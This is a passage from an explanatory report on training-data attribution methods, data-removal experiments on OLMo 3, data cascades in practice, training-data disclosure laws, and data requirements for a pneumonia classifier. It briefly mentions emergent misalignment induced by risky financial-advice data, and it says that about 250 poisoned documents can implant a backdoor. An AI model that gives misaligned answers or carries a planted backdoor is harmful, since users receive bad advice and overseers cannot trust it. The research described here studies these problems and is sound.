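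$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes G, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \quad G=\mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$, so a computer only has to invert the two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have about 34 million. This approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC keeps the directions that $A$ and $G$ define but measures the curvature along each direction again from the data, which corrects part of the error.

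*DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that uses four graphics processors to run EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion weights. These runs compressed the gradients heavily and scored 512 training sequences, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

### Datamodels

Datamodels take a different approach. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, record the output of interest each time, and fit a linear function from the included examples to the output:

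$$\hat{f}(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, \mathbf{1}[i \in S]$$

Here $S$ is the subset, $\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$ is 1 if example $i$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. The method doesn't require looking inside the model or computing a gradient.

For an invented case with three training photographs, let A and B be nearly identical pictures of a camel on grass, and let C be a cow on grass. The output is the probability of "camel" that the model gives for a new photograph of a camel on grass. There are eight possible training sets, so a researcher could train on all of them. (Such tiny sets would not really train a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same for large ones.)

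| Training photographs | Actual output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 35% |
| A | 80% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 65% |
| C | 10% | 25% |
| A and B | 80% | 95% |
| A and C | 70% | 55% |
| B and C | 70% | 55% |
| A, B and C | 70% | 85% |

The least-squares fit is $35 + 30A + 30B - 10C$. The coefficient for A is the average output with A (75%) minus the average without it (45%).

A leave-one-out test on the full set would instead suggest that neither A nor B has any influence, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 70%. Yet removing both cuts the output to 10%. The linear fit correctly predicts this 60-point drop, but it wrongly predicts a 30-point drop when only one is removed. A single score per photograph cannot describe a case where either photograph is enough to keep the output at 70%. Real training sets contain a great deal of this redundancy.

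The other drawback is the amount of computation required. With thousands of examples, researchers can't train on every subset, so they sample subsets at random, and they still need many training runs to estimate all the coefficients. This is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a large language model.

### How researchers score the methods

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) draw 300 random subsets, each containing 1% of the training data, and train a new model without each subset. For each test case, they compute the rank correlation, across the 300 models, between the actual change in loss and the change the method predicted. The LDS is the average of these correlations over test cases. It is 1 if the method ranks the removals in the right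 order and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions, so a method can score well and still get the sizes wrong. In the camel example, the linear fit predicts changes of −30, −30 and +10 points when A, B or C is removed from the full set. The actual changes are 0, 0 and +10. The two lists have the same order, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though two of the three predictions are off by 30 points.

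LDS uses random subsets of the training data, whereas developers who want to get rid of a behaviour remove the examples with the highest scores. A high LDS is therefore indirect evidence that such a removal would work.

By this measure, the established methods do badly on deep networks. Ilyas and Engstrom tested EK-FAC and TRAK (which compares randomly compressed gradients) by removing random 1% subsets from the training set of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The methods' predictions had correlations of about 0.25 with the true losses. For a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, the predictions were no better than guessing.

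### Following the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two tests. Because training is a series of small updates, MAGIC can use the chain rule to calculate how a slight change in one example's weight would have affected every later update and the final model. This avoids the Hessian.

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with how the test output depends on the model's final weights. It then reloads the state before the last update and works out how much each example in that batch affected the output through the update, and how the output depended on the earlier weights. Repeating this back to the start of training and adding up each example's contributions gives the exact influence function for that training run. The remaining error comes from extrapolating from a slight change to a complete removal, and it grows with the share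 of data removed. Predictions were nearly perfect when 1% of the data was removed but noticeably worse at 20%.

The method is this precise only if the seed and the order of the data stay fixed, so its results apply to one particular model. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the weights of the examples have well-behaved effects, and many standard training procedures aren't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could avoid this problem by treating the model after a few hundred updates as the starting point, but then the method doesn't measure the influence of the data used in those first updates.

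Each test case also needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is about 15 minutes on one processor for one strange output from a small classifier, but hundreds of outputs from a large model need far more compute. Chen and colleagues tried to use fewer passes by measuring weighted combinations of test cases. For 500 test images, the LDS was 0.34 with 50 passes, 0.45 with 100 and 0.91 with the full 500. Using a tenth of the passes thus lost more than half of the accuracy, though their method still beat the other shortcuts they tried.

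#### Long training runs

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found a more basic limit in *MathaMAGICal*, which tests MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as $88 \times 2 = 176$, descriptions in words, and code. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, and the test problems reversed the order.

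When Lee and colleagues traced the smaller model's whole run of 30,518 updates, the running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite but not useful, with an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 updates in the larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. Longer windows could fail badly. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 over 400 updates, although the researchers had also changed the batch size.

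The windows also allowed a comparison between runs. With a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the ranking of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the original ranking, so a block's influence rank in one run is almost no help in predicting its rank in another. The pattern across formats was much more stable, with worked examples and isolated facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks.

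Lee and colleagues then deleted each format in turn from the middle of training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Without isolated facts it solved 126, and deleting either of the other formats made little difference. The test used the same format as the worked examples, so the scores reflect familiarity with the format as well as skill at arithmetic. Even so, developers can get a repeatable answer about which kind of data mattered when they can't get one about individual documents.

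Faster methods may do as well as MAGIC over short training runs. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) introduces AdamW-influence, an approximation that accounts for how the common AdamW optimiser rescales updates, and identifies the size and number of updates as the main remaining sources of error. Liu and colleagues compared it with MAGIC on GPT-2 by removing 50 training sequences one at a time and retraining. AdamW-influence had a correlation of 0.845 with the true changes, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, and it took less time. But each run had only 16 updates (512 sequences in batches of 32), so the result is weak evidence about a full training run.

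### Different methods pick different examples

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal activity, the similarity of texts according to a separate embedding model, and shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little with each other across models and tasks, and rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation. If several methods pointed to the same examples, a developer might trust the result without retraining the model.

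Schoenegger and Roth also tested an easier form of agreement. For pairs of documents, they checked whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when the two methods used the same kind of information.

Reading the top-ranked examples explained some of the disagreement between methods. Word-matching methods often picked documents that shared a prompt template with the test case. Methods that used gradients, internal activity or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, which have little in common except that the assistant isn't solving a task. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find out which rankings were right. They warn that, because the methods disagree, someone could choose one that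 attributes the behaviour to data they already suspect.

Berdoz and colleagues did retrain a model to test their method. It reverses the usual approach by adjusting the model slightly to make a generated text more or less likely, then finding the training passages whose loss changes most. They trained a small model on books from Project Gutenberg and generated texts with it. For each text, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages ranked highest by their method or by one of three competing methods, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained the model. The loss on the text rose most when their method chose the passages. This is direct evidence that the ranking identifies influential passages, but it covers only four generated texts and a training set of about two million tokens.

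### Removing the examples that attribution finds

A stricter test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. In 2026, a research team tried this with OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers publish the training data. They started from a seven-billion-weight version that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", an extra stage of 100 billion tokens with a high share of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data.

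They ranked the examples in four ways. The first was EK-FAC, and the second was a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a behaviour from the model's internal activity. The third compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on each document with how it changed that activity on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was a language-model judge that scored every example on how likely it was to encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.

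#### A known bad source

The team first tested the methods on a case where they knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, as narrow bad advice had in other models. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained on the rest.

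| How the team chose what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC was hardly better than chance. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so sampling noise alone could explain the gap between 12.15% and 13.94%. EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activity method but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed doesn't fully explain the result. The judge's task was the easiest, because any careful reader could spot the bad advice. Its 0% was also measured on the usual test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model with such a score can still show misalignment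 when a prompt resembles the bad data, and 163 of the bad examples remained in the training data.

#### Ordinary assistant behaviours

The team then studied behaviours that seemed to arise during OLMo 3's ordinary fine-tuning, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold type, and refusing harmful requests. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

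Targeted removal did no better than random removal for any behaviour except refusal, whichever method the team used. When the team trained a model only on coding examples and then added the documents that ranked highest for refusal, the model began refusing again, which strengthens the case that those documents caused the refusals.

Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still developed many of the broad behaviours. When the team deleted bold markup from the training data, the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

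The researchers offer two explanations. Examples throughout the dataset, even those about coding, may each push the model slightly towards validating feelings, much as lists of numbers could pass on a preference for owls. Or fine-tuning may bring out an assistant character that the model had already learned, rather than teach it these behaviours.

The researchers lean towards the second explanation. OLMo 3's mid-training data includes an instruction dataset that its developers later reused for fine-tuning. The researchers also took answers from the official fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed every behaviour except refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning had apparently taught. This is consistent with filtering having worked for refusal, but it doesn't explain why filtering failed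 for validating feelings.

Redundancy is a partial explanation compatible with both. As with photographs A and B, if thousands of examples are each enough to bring out a behaviour, removing a quarter of them changes nothing. The failed removals therefore show that no small group of fine-tuning examples was necessary. Data could still be the cause, because the character itself may have come from data at an earlier stage of training.

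#### How far the result extends

The shortcuts that made the experiment affordable also limit what it can show. On the team's test of assistant-like behaviour, the mid-trained model scored positive 14.5% of the time, their fine-tuned version 49%, and the official fine-tuned model 98%. The full dataset may teach things that a 1% sample teaches only weakly. LoRA could also matter, since Feng and colleagues found that hidden traits transferred much more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. If LoRA makes a model pick up general tendencies no matter which examples it is trained on, filtering would look less effective than it is.

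One reader of the experiment tried a quick replication of the bold-type result and found that removing bold from the right examples helped, but restricting the change to coding data did not. The reader could not reproduce the original gap, in which bold type rose from 29% of answers to 96% after fine-tuning. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold type in 69% of answers. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle errors, possibly because it used different questions.

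Another objection was that OLMo 3's mid-training already resembles fine-tuning, so the starting model was unusually poorly suited to studying where assistant behaviour comes from. The team had anticipated this and repeated some of the experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. From that checkpoint, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples differed more from one fine-tuned on the full mixture, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more when the model has no assistant character yet. The researchers also agreed that their result does not apply to filtering pretraining data.

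### Is attribution worth its cost?

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A list of influential documents applies to a training run that is already over, and those documents are not necessarily the ones to use next. Data that helped a model learn a skill may be useless to it afterwards, while data that had no effect may become useful once the model has the groundwork. A property that explains why certain documents mattered, such as a format or a style of reasoning, could carry over because developers can test it on new data.

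An attribution score can suggest which training data contributed to a behaviour, but only a controlled experiment can show that changing those data helps. Even if the change works, that doesn't prove the reason for making it was right.

In a 2025 study, researchers used EK-FAC to rank training documents by how much they contributed to toxic outputs from a model with 160 million weights. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. Penalising the same tokens also worked in models with up to a billion weights.

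Matlin and colleagues propose a test that could prove them wrong. Selection rules derived from attribution would compete on new data against rules that need less computing, such as filters that use a text classifier or a small model's prediction error. Every method would get the same total computing budget, which would include the computing used to discover the rule. Attribution would fail the test if the simpler rules did as well. They report no such experiment, and the standard suits developers planning a training run better than those investigating a fault in a finished model, who want only a diagnosis.

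Counting all the compute used could also change which methods look efficient. In the OLMo 3 experiment, the language-model judge used more compute than EK-FAC over the whole set of behaviours, because it had to reprocess the data for each one, while EK-FAC could reuse its curvature estimate. Retraining the models to check the answers used more compute than either method.

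## Why practitioners overlook training data

A developer who finds a fault in the data before training doesn't have to trace it back through a finished model. Interview studies suggest that many faults survive until users find them, even though developers spend a lot of time on data. *The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh et al., 2022) cites earlier interviews with 16 practitioners who spent over half their time on data preparation and did about 80% of those tasks by hand. The complaint is that developers clean and format the data they have but seldom check whether it represents the conditions in which the model will be used.

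### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of this problem. Between May and July 2020, the Google Research team interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, loan decisions and landslide detection. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts for the data problems each person described.

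They define a data cascade as a chain of compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm later and leaves a growing backlog of repairs. In the interviews, 92% of people described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a given project. The researchers sorted the cascades into four types:

| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A changeable physical world | 54.7% | Weather shifted roadside cameras slightly, and a model stopped detecting traffic violations |
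| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | An engineer built a writing tool without considering students who write English differently |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Data collectors left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators changed the format of medical robotics data, and four months of it became useless |

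One cascade of the second type began when a wildlife conservation team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The team deployed the model without knowing that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Patrollers then told the team that the predicted locations were wrong, and the team discovered the gap only by working with them. Patrollers were already scarce, so following the model could have concentrated them in some areas and moved the poaching to others. Many teams in the study consulted subject experts, but mostly to collect data or to help with a model that was already failing.

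Cascades from the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use because of small specks of dust.

The 92% is the share of people who recalled a problem when interviewed about data problems, not the share of projects that failed. The problems ranged from wasted time to harm to patients. Sambasivan and colleagues found participants through professional networks and referrals, and did not ask how often the same teams had comparable trouble with their models or software. They say that most cascades were avoidable, which is plausible but relies on hindsight and a few cases that went well. In one of those cases, an aquaculture team's field notes were so detailed that a record of a lunch break saved a large part of its dataset.

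The problems also varied by region. Conflicting incentives affected 8 of the 14 people working in African countries but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. These numbers are small, but the difference probably arose because the American teams could mostly start from existing sources such as satellite images, while the others usually had to collect data from scratch, often through nurses, farmers or patrollers who had other jobs to do.

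### What changed by 2026

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on automotive and other safety-critical AI, and the rest on telecoms, industrial automation, data services and foundation models. The study aimed to describe types of problems, so it gives no percentages. One researcher coded all the interviews, and some participants were recruited through referrals.

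Sambasivan and colleagues had mostly described neglect of data, but many of the 2026 interviewees worked in organisations with mature data practices, and faults still spread. This was partly because each team owned one source, model or check and nobody owned the whole chain, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

Practitioners now also use models for much of the checking. One engineer's team works with laser scans of roads on which annotators have marked the lanes. A script can't detect a misplaced marking, and there are too many scans for people to check. The team therefore trains a model on the annotations, runs it over the whole dataset and sends back any sequence with an unusually high loss. This catches isolated mistakes. But if the annotators all misplace one kind of marking in the same way, the model learns to misplace it too, so the loss stays low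 and the check misses the error.

The same circularity affects pseudolabels, which are labels assigned by a model instead of a person. In 2020, the checker was usually a person or a simple rule. When the checker is another model, a developer also has to ask what data trained it. One interviewee who worked on foundation models described AI-generated training text as an infinite loop of models training on their own data.

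Synthetic data can make a dataset look better covered than it is. Another interviewee pointed out that examples generated from a few real ones cluster around the originals, so the boundary between classes remains almost as poorly observed as before. A thousand synthetic variants of 20 photographs of camels on sand might not include a single camel on grass. Others had good reasons to use synthetic data, because it added something their real data lacked. One trusted distances from computer-generated scenes, which were exact, more than unreliable outdoor measurements. Another used artificial scenarios to cover rare events.

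### Credit goes to models

The title of the 2021 study quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Practitioners told the researchers that improvements to data were hard to track and earned little reward, while papers about models brought citations, jobs and places on research programmes. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for data collection, and some teams responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations. University courses used small, clean datasets, so graduates had little practice in collecting data or training annotators.

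Incentives could be just as poor for the people who collected the data. A community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the records were good, and eventually lost the motivation to keep them well. Paying more did not always help, because high payments sometimes led collectors to oversample and skew the data.

In research, benchmarks strengthen the preference for working on models rather than data. A benchmark is a dataset on which everyone trains and tests, so that differences in score reflect differences in method. This only works if the data stay the same. A researcher who corrects the labels can no longer compare the new scores with the old ones. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) describes a vicious circle in which nobody needs to explain or document the dataset because it is fixed, and the work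 that went into it then earns even less recognition because it is undocumented. The paper adds that papers about datasets alone rarely got into the top conferences and that the leading textbooks contained little about data.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue mostly from earlier literature and do not measure how much credit data work received. They were also writing when research culture was beginning to change. Ng's competition with a fixed model and the NeurIPS workshop on data-centric AI both took place later in 2021.

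### Tests that share the data's faults

Better incentives would not be enough, because the usual test can fail to show a developer that anything is wrong. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, they have the same gaps, wrong labels, and shortcuts.

Sambasivan and colleagues use poaching to make this point. Suppose poachers made 1,000 attacks and rangers recorded only 200, nearly all close to roads. A model trained on some of those records might predict 90% of the recorded attacks but only 10% of the unrecorded ones. It would then predict 180 recorded attacks and 80 unrecorded ones, or 26% of the total. Testing it on held-back records would give a score of 90% and could not reveal this shortfall.

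Collecting more data from the same source cannot fill some gaps. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed a product owner who analyses crashes using recordings from the vehicles involved. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that the product owner estimates account for 95% of fatal accidents.

Wrong labels can make a test misleading. One interviewee in the 2020 study worked with an insurer's past decisions on claims and thought 10% to 15% of them were wrong. If the figure is 12% and the mistakes follow a pattern a model can learn, then on a test that uses the same insurer's labels, a model that copies every mistake scores 100%, while a model that decides every claim correctly scores 88%. A developer who trusts the test will choose the worse model. To notice the problem, the developer would need a second opinion on the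 claims, just as the poaching team needed the patrollers.

### Too much data, and too far away

Nobody can read a modern pretraining corpus. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words. Reading a sample will reveal common faults, but a sample of 10,000 documents would very probably contain none of the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to implant a backdoor.

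This conflicts with practitioners' advice on making good data. Cha and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning experts, who worked on projects in South Korea or the United States, to describe how they would build a dataset for a real application. No two described the same process, but they agreed that people have to check data by hand and that knowing which data to fix takes experience. That advice suits a dataset of a few thousand product defects, but developers working with trillions of words have to rely on automatic filters and model judges, which brings back the circularity.

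People who deploy a model often can't examine its training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that companies using AI tools for hiring cannot assess their own legal exposure without some information about that data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers argued more broadly to a US appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data.

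That goes somewhat too far, because a company can test a hiring tool on its own past applicants, and a hospital can test a diagnostic model on its own patients. But the researchers also mention benchmark contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. This is hard to rule out without seeing the data. Knowing where the data came from also helps a buyer decide which groups or conditions to test.

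### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now oblige developers to publish something about their training data. California's AB 2013, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to the public in California, including free ones. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, and to do so again before each release or substantial modification. It must cover twelve items, including:

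- the sources or owners of the datasets, how large they are and what types of data they contain
- how the datasets serve the purpose of the system
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the data were collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data

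California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, note that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. As the statute is worded, such a company has to describe the data it used itself, so its customers may learn little about the original model's pretraining.

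The law's practical force is uncertain. It doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that it has no enforcement provision of its own, so California's attorney general would have to act under a general law on unfair competition. xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block it, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. The appeal judges also appeared sceptical at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

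The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded the five summaries they had found by March 2026. Four passed, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. None of the five came from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Small teams had complied, so the work involved evidently did not stop the leading developers. The count predates enforcement, and those developers may have published summaries since.

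*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, October 2026) argues that even more detailed summaries would omit what matters most, which is why developers chose the data they did. OpenAI's disclosure under the California law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data, but it doesn't explain how the company's web crawler selects pages. Earlier research on crawlers indicates that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards tends to present improvised decisions as a tidy plan.

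The criticism is largely right, though the California law does require developers to state how the data serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. A developer can meet both requirements in a sentence or two without mentioning the sources it rejected or the trade-offs it made. A summary can also omit a dataset's composition. If such a law had covered the pneumonia models described earlier, their developers could have named both hospitals and the number of X-rays without giving the share of images labelled as pneumonia at each. The difference between those shares created the shortcut. A few such figures would be more useful to a buyer concerned about robustness than a complete list of sources.

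### When less attention to data is reasonable

General methods trained on large amounts of data have repeatedly beaten systems carefully built by experts. Sambasivan and colleagues quote a quip attributed to Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. They cite it as a sign of hostility to expertise, but it also reflects a real experience. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) transcribes a 2024 discussion among statisticians in which the computer scientist Eric Xing made the case for scale. Language models learn one general task, predicting the next token, from enormous amounts of text. They use very little of what linguists know about grammar, yet they outperform the earlier systems that encoded such knowledge.

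This is strong evidence against building expert rules into a model, but much weaker evidence against choosing data carefully, because language model developers also filter their corpora and fine-tune on selected examples. In the image experiments described earlier, neither careful curation nor adding more images of the same kind reliably raised effective robustness.

Xihong Lin, another statistician at the discussion, argued that the fairness of a dataset matters more than its size. Her example was polygenic risk scores, which predict disease from many genetic variants. Over the past 20 years, 86% of the underlying genetic studies have been in European populations. The scores are about half as accurate in Asian populations as in European ones, and about a quarter as accurate in African populations. More European data would reduce random error in the scores but would do little to close this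 gap.

Cost is a better excuse for overlooking training data. The experts whom Cha and colleagues interviewed had to balance cost against scale, consistency and validity, and they knew of no sure way to tell which change to the data would improve a model. A developer therefore pays for new labels without knowing how much they will help. Even changes guided by attribution methods can fail. In the OLMo 3 experiments, removing the examples that these methods ranked highest usually worked no better than removing examples at random. If a team can improve its model cheaply and sees no sign of a fault in its data, it may reasonably start with the model.

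The leading laboratories no longer ignore training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* says that developers invest significant resources and experimentation in choosing and processing data, and treat the results as their models' secret recipe. Lawyers wrote the article to explain trade-secret risk, and it gives no figures, so the size of the investment is unclear. Because developers keep this work secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the money buys better data or only more of it.

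The charge of neglect is therefore strongest for academic machine learning up to about 2021, when benchmarks and career incentives both favoured work on models, and for teams around 2020 that built high-stakes applications on newly collected data with small budgets. The 2020 interviews have not been repeated, so nobody knows how much such teams have improved since. The charge is weak for companies that deploy models whose training data they are not allowed to see. At the large developers of 2026, faults in the data are more likely to survive because the datasets are too big to read, the checkers have the same blind spots and no one person is responsible for the whole process than because of neglect.

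## Turning robustness into requirements on the data

A team can notice that something is missing from a dataset only if it has decided what the dataset should contain. A data requirement records such a decision in a checkable form, such as "no hospital supplies more than 20% of the training images". For robustness, the team needs to write the specification before collecting the data, rather than fit it to data it already has. The team describes the conditions of use, lists the changes the model must withstand, sets a threshold for each subgroup, and only then works out what the data must contain. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, follows a similar order, from the intended application through risks and criteria to measures, some of which concern data.

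### A classifier for unfamiliar hospitals

Suppose a company wants to sell a pneumonia classifier to hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The classifier will read frontal chest X-rays of adults and move suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The hospitals use four types of scanner, a fixed and a portable X-ray machine from each of two makers. Children, side views and machines from other makers are outside the stated range of use.

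Within that range, the classifier must withstand a move to a new hospital, a change between the four scanner types, and pneumonia rates from 2% to 35%. Freiesleben and Grote call these changes modifiers, and the permitted extent of each change its domain.

The company also needs a tolerance. It requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for every scanner type, where sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier flags. At 90%, one patient in ten with pneumonia waits in the ordinary queue, and whether that is acceptable is a medical judgement. A classifier that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%, so the company also requires a specificity of at least 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the classifier does not flag.

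#### How many patients the test needs

Suppose the classifier detects 186 of 200 pneumonia cases from one scanner type, or 93%. This looks like a pass, but a classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would do at least this well about one time in ten. The company therefore requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be at least 90%. A common choice for proportions is the Wilson interval, whose lower bound is

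$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed sensitivity, $n$ is the number of patients with pneumonia, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 186 detections in 200 cases, the bound is 88.6%, so the test does not establish 90%. For 465 in 500, also 93%, the bound is 90.4%, and the classifier passes.

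There is a quicker way to apply the rule. The bound reaches 90% exactly when

$$\hat p \ge 0.9 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

With 200 patients, the classifier would need 189 detections. The company would need about 385 patients at an observed sensitivity of 93%, and about 865 at 92%.

These are minimum numbers, because the observed sensitivity varies between samples of patients. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 93% would pass a 500-patient test only about 60% of the time, and would pass for all four scanner types about one time in seven. With 930 patients for each type, it would pass each test 90% of the time and all four about two times in three. A company that expects its classifier to be only slightly above the threshold should plan for a large test set or improve the classifier first.

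The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Five X-rays of one patient are not five cases.

#### What the data must contain

The company can now write its data requirements:

| | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | At least 12 hospitals supply training images, and none supplies more than 20% of them | Dependence on one hospital's habits |
| D2 | Each scanner type supplies at least 2,000 training images with pneumonia | Poor performance on a rare scanner |
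| D3 | In every hospital and scanner type, the share of training images with pneumonia is within 2 percentage points of the overall share | Hospital or scanner as a shortcut |
| D4 | All patients are adults, and those with and without pneumonia have similar mixes of age and sex | Age or sex as a shortcut |
| D5 | Every hospital labels by one written definition of pneumonia, and two radiologists check each test label without knowing the hospital | Labels that differ between hospitals |
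| D6 | Test images come from ten hospitals that supplied no training images, with at least 500 pneumonia patients per scanner type and one image per patient | A test that shares the training data's faults |

D3 would have ruled out the real chest X-ray collection described earlier, in which pneumonia labels were far more common at one hospital than at the others. However, hospitals use portable machines for the sickest patients, so pneumonia really is more common in those images, and a classifier that used this fact might do better at hospitals with the same pattern. By adopting D3, the company gives up this possible advantage because it does not know whether its customers have that pattern.

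Only the 500 in D6 follows from a calculation. The 12 hospitals and 2,000 images are guesses, because there is no comparable formula for how much training data a given sensitivity requires. The company would have to train trial versions and revise the numbers.

### A pedestrian detector specified in full

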